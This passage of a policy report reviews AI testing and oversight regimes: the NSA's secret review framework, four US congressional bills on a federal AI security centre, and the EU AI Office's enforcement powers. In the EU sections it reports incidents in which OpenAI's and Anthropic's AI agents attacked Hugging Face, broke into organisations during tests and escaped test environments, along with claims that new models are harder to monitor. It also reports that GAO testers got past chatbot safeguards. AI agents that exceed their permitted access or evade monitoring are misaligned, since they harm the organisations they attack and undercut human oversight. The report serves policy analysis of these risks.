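The messages' dates show that officials were clearing partners more than a month before they finished the framework. The source of the names suggests that companies proposed partners from their own customers. This is milder than the government picking them, though officials could still leave a customer out. In November the framework was still secret, and Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal.

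### Who checks the NSA?

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It also criticises the lack of criteria for trusted partners, which means a bank or hospital network cannot tell whether it qualifies for early access or why a competitor received it.

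The Federation proposes leaving the final decision to federal agencies but adding independent assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These centres already have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers. It also proposes that NIST publish the criteria for partners, after consulting the NSA and CISA. Publishing the criteria is easy to defend, since knowing what kinds of organisation qualify would not help an attacker. The assessors could judge a model without worrying about its developer, but they would not be fully independent, because they depend on contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA.

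Supporters of a voluntary review worry about delay. A new model may lead the field for only a few months, and a 90-day review could use up much of that time. The president would also need Congress to make submission mandatory, whereas a voluntary scheme could start within weeks.

Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* also defends the secrecy. It argues that nobody can yet certify a model as safe, and that the review's real purpose is to give the government a head start on new capabilities, both for defence and for its own cyber operations. A state would reasonably keep that knowledge private. But this argument gives up the claim that the review protects the public from unsafe models, which is how many people would understand its purpose.

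Critics doubt that the scheme is voluntary. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes this claim in its title, and the analysis on Mondaq predicted in June that developers might feel obliged to take part to avoid national security scrutiny and reputational damage. The events of June and July support the critics. A company that accepts an informal request has little to challenge in court, whereas a published licensing law would at least set out what the company had to do and let it challenge a refusal.

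Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* accepts that some test details must stay secret but says there is no reason to hide definitions and general criteria. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has shown that partial disclosure is possible. On 18 November it published the results of covert tests of Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. Its investigators got round each platform's safeguards in less than 12 hours of testing and obtained information that could help someone plan an attack. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*, the GAO withheld the prompts and methods and did not name individual platforms in its detailed findings. Readers could therefore learn that safeguards had failed without learning how to defeat them, although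 the tests were too few to compare the platforms.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump and technology executives signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The 308-word text asks leading developers to follow safety protocols and set up teams to monitor their own progress, according to AP's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*. David Robinson, who had recently left a senior post on OpenAI's safety team, told AP that the accord was "no substitute for hard law".

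Auditors can check whether a company follows its own procedures, but they cannot replace government testers because they would normally lack the classified knowledge needed to judge whether a model gives an attacker something new. The two could work well together if auditors confirmed that a company had acted on the government's findings. The administration has so far explained little about how the accord will work.

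Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force, a group of advisers with 120 days to complete its task. Gizmodo reported in October that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. If the 120 days began that month, they end in early 2027. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that the advisers met on 12 November and discussed national standards for developers to report safety incidents, and ways to encourage banks, energy companies and other critical services to report attacks without fear of legal consequences. These measures would help the government learn about failures after they happen. The article does not mention testing before release.

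CAISI's place in this arrangement is still uncertain. When the Associated Press asked about it in November, the White House did not answer specific questions and pointed to the new force and to a report on risks that Trump had commissioned from his science advisers (AP, *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*). CAISI did much of the known technical work in the Fable and GPT-5.6 cases, but neither the order nor any decision published since guarantees it a role in the next case.

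Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director who implemented the June order, lost his post on 19 November, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. He had clashed with colleagues and industry over how to increase oversight of leading models without burdensome rules. His successor is Kirsten Davies, previously the Defense Department's chief information officer.

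## Bills to write the US centre into law

The American centre exists only at the executive's discretion. In 2026 members of Congress put forward four bills that would give it a basis in statute, but none had become law by the start of December. The bills differ on the centre's budget, its place in government and whether AI developers should have any obligations to it.

The legal force of a clause depends mostly on its verb. "Shall" creates a duty, usually for the centre's director or the commerce secretary, while "may" leaves the decision to that official. Companies can decline to be bound by a "voluntary" standard or agreement.

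### The Senate bill

Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, reintroduced the Future of AI Innovation Act on 26 February. According to *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (Office of Senator Todd Young, 2026), the bill would formally establish the centre at NIST, where it would write voluntary standards with companies and federal agencies. It would also develop benchmarks, evaluations and standards for documenting AI systems. NIST would run testbeds with the Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation and private companies, so that developers could examine what their systems can and cannot do.

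The sponsors' summary mentions no budget for the centre, no special hiring powers and no duties for developers. Young and Cantwell revised the bill to fit the Action Plan and the Commerce Department's renaming of the centre, so the bill would mostly write into law work that is already under way.

A House bill of 27 April, the American Leadership in AI Act, would also put the centre in NIST. The summary in BillTrack50's *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) lists safety among the subjects of the standards. The Commerce Department had removed that word from the centre's tasks in 2025. The bill went to seven committees the day it was introduced, and BillTrack50 records no action since.

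### The House draft

On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) for public comment. The draft lists 27 duties that the centre's director "shall" carry out, including developing voluntary security standards, evaluating American and foreign systems, and studying the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. A few duties, such as listing occupations that need more training, have little to do with assessing models.

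The draft would also restore the centre's role in content authentication, which it lost in June 2025. The director would have to develop tools and voluntary guidelines for detecting synthetic content, tracing where content came from and labelling it, for instance with watermarks.

The draft would have the commerce secretary establish the centre but does not place it in NIST. The secretary could hire any number of technical experts outside the usual civil service rules and pay them up to the vice president's salary. Congress would authorise $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, and the centre could charge fees to large developers and to the auditors it licensed. The statute establishing the centre would expire three years after enactment.

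Unlike the Senate bill, the draft would place duties on companies. Its rules apply to developers of frontier models that have annual revenue above $50 million. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers would have to publish a report on each new model by the time it is released, including the results of any risk assessment. They would also have to tell the centre within 15 days about incidents such as the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control. Developers with revenue above $500 million would also have to write, implement, comply with and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

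The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. A violation lasting a full year could therefore cost a company up to $365 million, which is 73% of annual revenue at the $500 million threshold and 0.7% at $50 billion.

None of these duties requires a developer to give the centre a model. The director would evaluate systems using public information, whatever companies volunteered, and reports from private auditors.

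### Licensed auditors

The draft calls these auditors independent verification organizations. The centre's director would license them, but only after finding that an applicant was independent of the AI industry and that its methods were adequate to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in any of three ways: giving help with weapons of mass destruction beyond what is publicly available, carrying out a cyber-attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The risk is acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it.

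This test is demanding because an auditor would have to judge events far rarer than a successful attack on a cyber range and weigh them against benefits nobody has seen yet.

Every developer with revenue above $500 million would have to hire a licensed auditor within a year of enactment and undergo an audit every six months. The developer would have to give the auditor, a private firm, access to its records, staff and systems. The centre itself has no legal right to such access, but it could demand the full audit report with its supporting material and order extra audits to check a finding.

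The auditor would list any corrective actions it recommended. Within 30 days of the audit, the developer would tell the centre what it had done or intended to do, and attach the auditor's signed opinion on whether that was enough. Within 14 days of that report, the developer would send the auditor an account of the actions it had taken, "if any". A developer could therefore reject every recommendation, as long as it hired the auditor, gave it access and reported honestly.

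A developer must comply with its own framework, so an audit showing that it had broken the framework could still lead to a penalty. If the audit showed only that the framework was too weak, the developer could leave it unchanged unless the Commerce Department had set stricter requirements by regulation, which the draft says it "may" do. An auditor who decided that a breach of the audit rules posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the case within seven days to the attorney general, who could then ask a court for an injunction.

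The draft also protects auditors from lawsuits if a model they have checked causes a catastrophe, except where their wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury. This would make the work easier to take on but would remove one reason to be careful. The main remaining penalty is losing their licence, which the director must revoke if models the auditor verified fail to keep risk at an acceptable level.

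Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed this approach, argues that competing auditors can improve their methods faster than legislators can amend a law. Competition could also weaken audits, since developers choose and pay their auditors and have a reason to prefer lenient ones. Fathom also wants the government to be able to press companies to close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, warns instead that too few firms will qualify as auditors and that delays will hold back new developers. It also reports that Representative Josh Gottheimer considers private audits insufficient and wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models.

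Obernolte and Trahan introduced the bill's successor, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the auditors instead of the centre's director, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The centre would therefore lose the task that came closest to giving it authority over companies. Large developers would undergo annual independent audits, but only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would need a licensed auditor. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the new office's only basis in the bill is a single line in the definitions.

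### The committee bill

Obernolte also introduced a narrower bill on 18 June, with sponsors from both parties. The 16 June text of the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation within NIST. The House Science Committee later took up a substitute text (House Science Committee, 2026) that would also have NIST's leadership create the centre.

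Under the June text, the director "shall" evaluate frontier systems from the United States and its adversaries, look for security flaws, and support NIST's laboratories in writing standards. The director would also set up a process for "voluntary agreements" with developers, covering both unclassified and classified tests. The centre's present mandate does not include classified tests. The text would give the centre a clear legal basis for handling sensitive questions itself, though developers could still refuse to take part.

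The director would have 180 days to publish a definition of frontier systems based on what they can do. The draft's threshold depends on computing power instead, so it could miss a model that becomes dangerous through more efficient training. Unlike the classified threshold under the June order, the published definition would be available to developers and outside experts.

The bill gives the director no power to make rules or enforce them. It authorises $20 million a year for 2027 to 2032, and the centre's statute would expire five years after enactment. The secretary could pay technical experts as much as the draft allowed, but could appoint "not more than 15 personnel under this subsection". Read literally, that limit also covers the centre's ordinary staff, since the same subsection provides for them. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* describes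 the limit as a cap on technical experts alone, which is probably what the drafters meant.

| Task | Future of AI Innovation Act | Great American AI Act | AI Security and Innovation Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards | "Voluntary" guidelines and standards, written with companies and agencies | Director "shall" develop guidelines and "voluntary standards" | Director "shall" support NIST's work on standards and publish the results; adoption is "voluntary" |
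| Testing | Benchmarks, evaluations and testbeds | Director "shall" evaluate American and foreign systems | Director "shall" evaluate frontier systems and "may" publish the results; developers take part through "voluntary agreements" |
| Emerging risks | Tools for assessing security risks | Director "shall" study advanced systems and report yearly on new capabilities | Secretary "shall" report yearly on new capabilities |
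| Content authentication | Not in the sponsors' summary | Director "shall" develop tools and "voluntary guidelines" | None |

On the same day, the committee approved a separate bill, the Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act, which would direct NIST to support research and standards for determining the origin of digital content.

### $100 million or $20 million

The draft would authorise $100 million a year for the centre, slightly more than the British institute's present budget. The committee bill would authorise $20 million, double the $10 million that Congress provided for 2026. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year and could provide less.

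Transformer attributes the lower figure to a House rule that stops new bills from authorising more for an agency than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. The ceiling for the centre was $20 million. Two of Transformer's sources said this prevented members from formally introducing larger amounts. Roll Call, however, reports that Obernolte offered a $100 million amendment at the House Science Committee's meeting on 25 June and then withdrew it. The committee's own record lists a funding amendment that Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat, offered and withdrew, and one from Obernolte to let the centre hire as many experts as it needed.

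Nobody on the committee seems to have defended $20 million as the right amount. Obernolte called it "insufficient", though he admitted he did not know the correct figure. Brian Babin, the Republican chairman, said in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* that funding should perhaps exceed even the amounts in the proposed amendments, but he did not want a dispute over money to endanger the bill. The committee then approved it unanimously.

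### What a statute would protect

Obernolte's main argument for writing the centre into law is continuity. In January he told a hearing that it was unhealthy for each administration to create a new agency, as MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reported. Transformer adds that a legal basis would make the centre harder for a hostile administration to abolish and might help it attract staff.

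Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, also supported writing the centre into law at that hearing. He wanted it to concentrate on standards, which he considered NIST's strength, while Obernolte stressed evaluations that other regulators could use.

Neither House text would have prevented the White House from removing Collin Burns as the centre's head after four days. The commerce secretary would appoint the director, and neither text limits the reasons for dismissal. The committee bill would not prevent another halt to publishing, because it says the director "may" release an evaluation but does not require it. The centre would need a developer's consent to publish information from that developer, and no government body could use the information to regulate the developer.

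A more useful protection, in both House texts, is that the director "shall be included" in any White House process on AI policy that involves several agencies. The director could also send advice straight to the National Security Council. Officials could ignore the director's advice, but guaranteed inclusion would still be a gain because the June order gave the centre no stated role in judging models.

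The expiry dates weaken the argument that the law would make the centre more stable. A researcher who joined the centre under the draft would know that its legal basis might expire in three years. Short terms give Congress a reason to revisit rules for a fast-changing technology, but lawmakers could let those rules expire without ending the testing centre's legal basis.

### Moving the centre out of NIST

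The draft would take the centre out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, according to Transformer. The committee bill would leave it in NIST and allow, but not require, the secretary to study moving it elsewhere in the department or creating a separate agency.

Some lawmakers have discussed going further and moving the centre out of the Commerce Department, whose job of promoting economic growth can conflict with warning people about an American product. Transformer's sources said that members had considered moving it to the departments of Energy, War or State. Energy has national security expertise and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, which would suit it to testing for weapons risks.

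Kratsios's view of NIST's strengths supports leaving the centre there, at least for standards. As with the British institute, companies may also trust NIST more because it cannot punish them, and a move to the War Department could reduce that trust. Anthropic, for example, refused the military unrestricted use of its models and might hesitate to hand over an unreleased one. Licensing auditors, however, fits poorly in an agency that does not regulate. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by creating a separate office.

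### The price in state laws

Obernolte and Trahan's draft tied the centre's future to a much more divisive question, whether federal law should override state laws on AI. Under the draft, no state could "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" a law specifically regulating the development of AI models for three years. States could still regulate how people deploy and use AI, and general laws, such as those on privacy and civil rights, would remain.

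Trahan's office said this would affect a California law requiring summaries of training data and parts of another on watermarking, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Federal duties would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. On watermarking, however, the centre's guidelines, which would be voluntary, could replace a binding state rule.

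Supporters argue that developers need one set of rules. Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor of the draft, warned that fifty different state laws could cause the US to fall behind China, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. The AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation, opposed any limit on states' power to protect workers. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, argued that states had acted on technology while Congress stalled.

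The critics could point to two earlier failures in Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and a later attempt to block state laws through the annual defence bill also failed, as Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) recounts. Transformer judged that the clause on state laws left the draft almost no chance of passing in this Congress. The committee bill contains no such clause, which helps explain why the vote on it was unanimous.

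The FRONTIER Act is narrower. It would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which federal law would displace only weaker state rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). This would answer much of the criticism, but someone would have to decide which of two differently designed laws is more protective. It would also give companies less of the uniformity that Houchin promised.

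### Where the bills stand

The Great American AI Act became 11 bills rather than one, partly because the full text would have gone to as many as eight House committees. By 17 September none of the bills that the Science Committee had approved, including the one on the centre, had reached the House floor. Obernolte hoped to combine them for a vote in December. The Senate bill appears not to have come to a vote.

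Bills that have not passed both chambers lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, and Democrats will then control the House and Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may advance a revised FRONTIER Act without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Her version would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors.

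Congress could also use the annual defence bill to write the centre into law. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which both House texts would amend, passed as part of the defence bill for 2021. The House has approved its defence bill for 2027, but a Senate vote to begin debate failed in July, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Lawmakers want to use the final text to tighten controls on chip exports to China, and the House version would renew a law on sharing information about cyber threats. It is still unclear whether negotiators will add a provision on the centre.

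## The European Union's AI Office

The EU's AI Office has a legal right to obtain information about a model and to examine it, which the British and American institutes lack. The office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and enforces the AI Act's rules for companies that develop general-purpose models. It belongs among the safety institutes because enforcing those rules requires assessing models, and it has technical staff to do this.

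### A decision and an act

The European Commission set up the office before the AI Act became law. *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) placed it within the Commission's department for digital policy. The decision made the office responsible for developing tools and benchmarks to evaluate general-purpose models, watching for unforeseen risks and investigating possible breaches of the coming act, as well as supporting the faster development and use of trustworthy AI in Europe. The Commission gave one office the tasks of testing AI and promoting it, which Britain had separated a few months earlier.

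The Commission can revise this decision by itself. The office's powers are harder to remove because they come from the AI Act. Under Article 64, the Commission is to develop the EU's expertise in AI through the office. Article 88 gives the Commission sole authority to enforce the rules on general-purpose models and requires it to entrust the work to the office. France, for example, has its own evaluation institute but cannot enforce these rules. Most of the powers formally belong to the Commission, so the EU's political executive decides whether to fine a developer.

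The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Omnibus, amended the act when it came into force in July 2026. It left the enforcement powers over model providers unchanged but widened the office's role over AI systems, the products that companies build on models. Under the amended Article 75, the office alone supervises most systems whose developer also made the underlying model, along with AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. Article 75a allows its officials to enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. The act contains no matching right of inspection for models, so officials who could search a developer's European office in a case about a chatbot would have to use the powers described below if the case were about the underlying model.

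### Systemic risk and the compute threshold

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". Article 3 defines this as a risk that is specific to the most advanced capabilities and has a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the model's reach or its effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The risk must also be able to spread widely through products built on the model. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the harms the Commission is concerned about: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber-attacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

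The definition is too vague for a developer to know whether its model qualifies, so Article 51 adds a presumption. A model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and therefore systemic risk, if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic calculations on decimal numbers.

A standard estimate multiplies six by the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and by the number of tokens in the training data. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four to work out how the parameter should change. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the total is:

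6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵

This is 3.6 times the threshold, which the model would have crossed after about 4.2 trillion tokens. It would be well below the 10²⁶ operations in the American House draft.

The estimate covers only the main training run, while the act's recitals also count fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. It also assumes that the model uses all its parameters for every token, but many recent models use only a fraction, and for those the formula counts only the active parameters. If the model in the example used 40 billion parameters for each token, the estimate would be 3.6 × 10²⁴, below the threshold, even though the model might be far more than a tenth as capable as one that used them all.

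The act allows for the threshold to wrongly include or exclude a model. Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific advisers, using criteria such as benchmark results and the number of business users. This makes the European threshold less rigid than one based on computing power alone, though someone must first notice that a model below the threshold may qualify.

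Under Article 55, a provider whose model has systemic risk must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, and reduce the risks. The provider must also protect the model from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

### From a request to a fine

The act sets out the Commission's powers over model providers roughly in order of severity.

| Power | When the Commission may use it | Safeguards for the provider |
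|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | To check compliance, or when the scientific panel needs the information for its work | The request must give its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of possible fines |
| Evaluation of the model (Article 92) | When the information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks | The office must first consult the AI Board, which represents member states; a request for access must give reasons and a deadline |
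| Request for measures (Article 93) | To enforce the duties in Articles 53 and 54, or after an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk | The provider may offer commitments instead |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | Where "necessary and appropriate" | The provider may offer commitments instead |
| Fine (Article 101) | After an intentional or negligent breach of the act, or a failure to provide information, access or measures | The Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the provider; the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine |

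The office may start a "structured dialogue" with the provider before using any of the first four powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that if a provider offers commitments during a dialogue about measures, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases. Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights that EU product law gives to other companies, including at least ten working days to respond before officials impose a measure, unless the matter is urgent.

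To evaluate a model, the Commission can request access through a programming interface or by deeper technical means, including the source code. It can also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Its right of access is stronger than any British or American tester's, but officials need one of the two grounds in Article 92 to use it. The act does not require developers to submit every new model for government testing, or to wait for approval before releasing one. Voluntary arrangements can therefore give testers earlier access, such as the British institute had to Mythos.

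Article 93 also makes technical testing important to enforcement. The Commission can order a provider to complete its documentation without first testing the model, but it can order a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation under Article 92 has given it serious grounds for concern. Its power to restrict or withdraw a model has no such explicit condition, although a court would probably expect strong evidence for such a drastic step. The office will therefore struggle to use its powers over the most dangerous models if it cannot evaluate them well.

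A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the office, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Under Article 90, the panel can issue a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or should count as having systemic risk. The panel cannot require the Commission to act, but an alert can prompt an evaluation, which panel members can carry out themselves.

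The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies to providers with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, and one with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to €15 million, or 15% of its turnover. Lawfare gives a lower maximum, 1% or €7.5 million, for refusing information or access, but Article 101 sets the same maximum for those refusals as for other breaches.

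### The code of practice

Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks but gives little detail on how. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, provides more. Independent experts drafted it in consultation with developers, researchers and campaign groups. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models. The third chapter, on safety and security, is for providers of models with systemic risk.

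Developers who sign the third chapter promise to write a framework that defines levels of risk and explains how they will decide whether a risk is acceptable. They then apply it to each model by identifying what could go wrong, running evaluations, putting safeguards in place, and sending the AI Office a report explaining why they consider the model safe enough to release. They also agree to use qualified external evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no suitable evaluator is available. The code sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. A signatory has five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, and two days if the model has caused serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure.

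The European Commission's first list of signatories to the code, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The Commission wrote in 2026 that most providers of the most advanced models had signed the code and were applying it.

Signing the code is voluntary, but providers must meet the duties behind it whether or not they sign. Those that don't sign must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that they compare their measures with those in the code, and warns that they may receive more requests for information. Signatories have a recognised way to show compliance, and the Commission takes their commitments into account when it sets a fine. The act presumes compliance only for providers that follow a European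 harmonised standard, although a 2024 study of the institutes suggested that signatories would get this presumption automatically. A separate code covers the marking of AI-generated content under Article 50.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Model providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. In the meantime, the AI Office held what it called technical compliance dialogues with developers. The Commission said it would continue to prefer these dialogues and might use its formal powers where dialogue was not enough.

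The AI Office used the first of those powers within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler's date is probably right, since his firm represents model providers in the EU and dealt with the office on their behalf.

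According to Mondaq, the office sent one set of requests about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models already on the market. It sent another to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in the informal dialogues. It asked these companies to provide the summaries and explain how they followed copyright law.

It is less clear whether a company could refuse to answer. Mätzler reports that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". Under the Omnibus's rules on AI systems, companies need not answer a simple request, but they risk a fine if they give a misleading answer. Mondaq describes the requests to model providers as legally binding. The text of the act supports this, because Article 101 allows a fine for ignoring a request under Article 91 and makes no exception for simple ones.

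The office soon turned to the summer's security incidents, in which OpenAI's agents attacked the model-hosting platform Hugging Face and Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during tests. In mid-September a Commission spokesman told developers that it was high time to get their most advanced models under control, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). A month later Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. The companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

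On 6 November the office sent both companies further questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said they had reported incidents, as the act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that she also said companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. The office's legal power to demand information is of little help when a company doesn't have that information. The questions covered the number of incidents, their effects in the EU and the changes each company had made since. The office also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

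Virkkunen also told reporters that the act obliges developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them. Article 55 requires evaluation but doesn't explicitly require outsiders to do it. The commitment to outside testing comes from the code, so it would be easier to enforce against OpenAI and Anthropic, which signed, than against a company that did not.

The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not fined anyone.

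### Does the act cover a model in testing?

The incidents happened during tests, and Article 2 exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. Some lawyers argue that this puts the incidents outside the Commission's authority. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply if a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* calls this a broad interpretation that could lead to the first court cases over these rules.

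The Commission can also cite Article 55, which requires providers to assess and reduce the risks of developing a model as well as of selling it. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. Anthropic's tests ran with live internet access because of a configuration error, and a court might have to decide whether an accident can turn a simulation into a real-world test. The lawyers' argument is weakest for any model that was already on sale when the company tested it.

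If the lawyers are right, the act has a serious gap, because the agents did their damage before the public could use the models involved. The official's reading narrows the gap, but the office still cannot intervene until an escape has happened. The safety code covers more of a model's development, though a company that has not signed it could point out that a code cannot extend the act.

### Who does the testing

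The AI Office does some technical work itself, including part of the international network's cybersecurity tests in 2025. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, is its lead scientific adviser and supports its work on model testing. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes him as an expert in the safety, verification and control of AI-enabled systems. The founding decision requires the office to work on evaluations with the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, another Commission body.

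Contractors supply additional expertise. The European Commission invited bids for technical assistance on AI safety, with one contract reserved for evaluating the safety and security of AI agents. According to etailment, the Commission is also building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself and is discussing this with Anthropic and OpenAI. These environments were still unfinished in September, so the office gained its right to evaluate models before its testing facilities were complete.

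### The criticisms

Critics doubt that the office has enough technical staff to check what developers tell it. In 2025 the Commission said the whole office had more than 125 people, including lawyers, economists and administrators. Uuk summarises an open letter to EU leaders from three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories point out that the act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results, and to use its full range of powers, up to fines and removal from the market.

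The founding decision staffed the office largely by moving people and money from elsewhere in the Commission. Lawmakers responded to the shortage of resources in the Omnibus with a new Article 64(3), under which the office "shall be allocated adequate resources". The European Parliament and Council added that this must not prejudge the budget, so the clause does not guarantee any posts. The Omnibus lets the office recover its costs from companies that break the rules on AI systems, but it adds no such provision for models, where testing is likely to be most expensive.

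The office can check a developer's account without testing the model. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), engineers and contractors can report breaches anonymously through a secure inbox, and companies that build products on someone else's model can file complaints about its provider under Article 89. These channels could expose a false statement or a hidden incident, but they are less useful when a developer is honestly mistaken about what its model can do, which only good tests would reveal.

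Others object to the AI Office being both tester and regulator. Unlike in the UK, anything a developer shows the testers could support a case against it. The Commission responds to this concern by starting with dialogue and using its formal powers only if needed. This should reassure developers with small problems to discuss, but a company that has found a serious fault still has a reason to consult its lawyers before telling the AI Office.

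Combining testing and enforcement in one office also has advantages. When OpenAI and Anthropic supplied too little information, the office could follow an informal inquiry with a formal request without persuading another body to act. The Commission must evaluate a model before ordering a provider to reduce a systemic risk, so a separate testing body would have to give it evidence strong enough to survive a legal challenge. The EU could protect the testers' judgement without splitting the office, for instance by publishing their technical findings separately from any decision on penalties.

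The Commission's political role is harder to separate from enforcement because the Commission also negotiates with the US government, and President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies. Commissioners could delay a justified case to avoid a dispute, or pursue a weak one to look firm. The Court of Justice can annul a fine the evidence does not support, but neither the scientific panel nor the office's own testers can make the Commission open a case.

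## South Korea's institute under the AI Basic Act

Like the EU, South Korea covers its testing body in a general law on AI, but it leaves enforcement to a ministry. The AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and lists the functions of the Korean AI Safety Institute, which has no powers over companies.

### An institute older than its law

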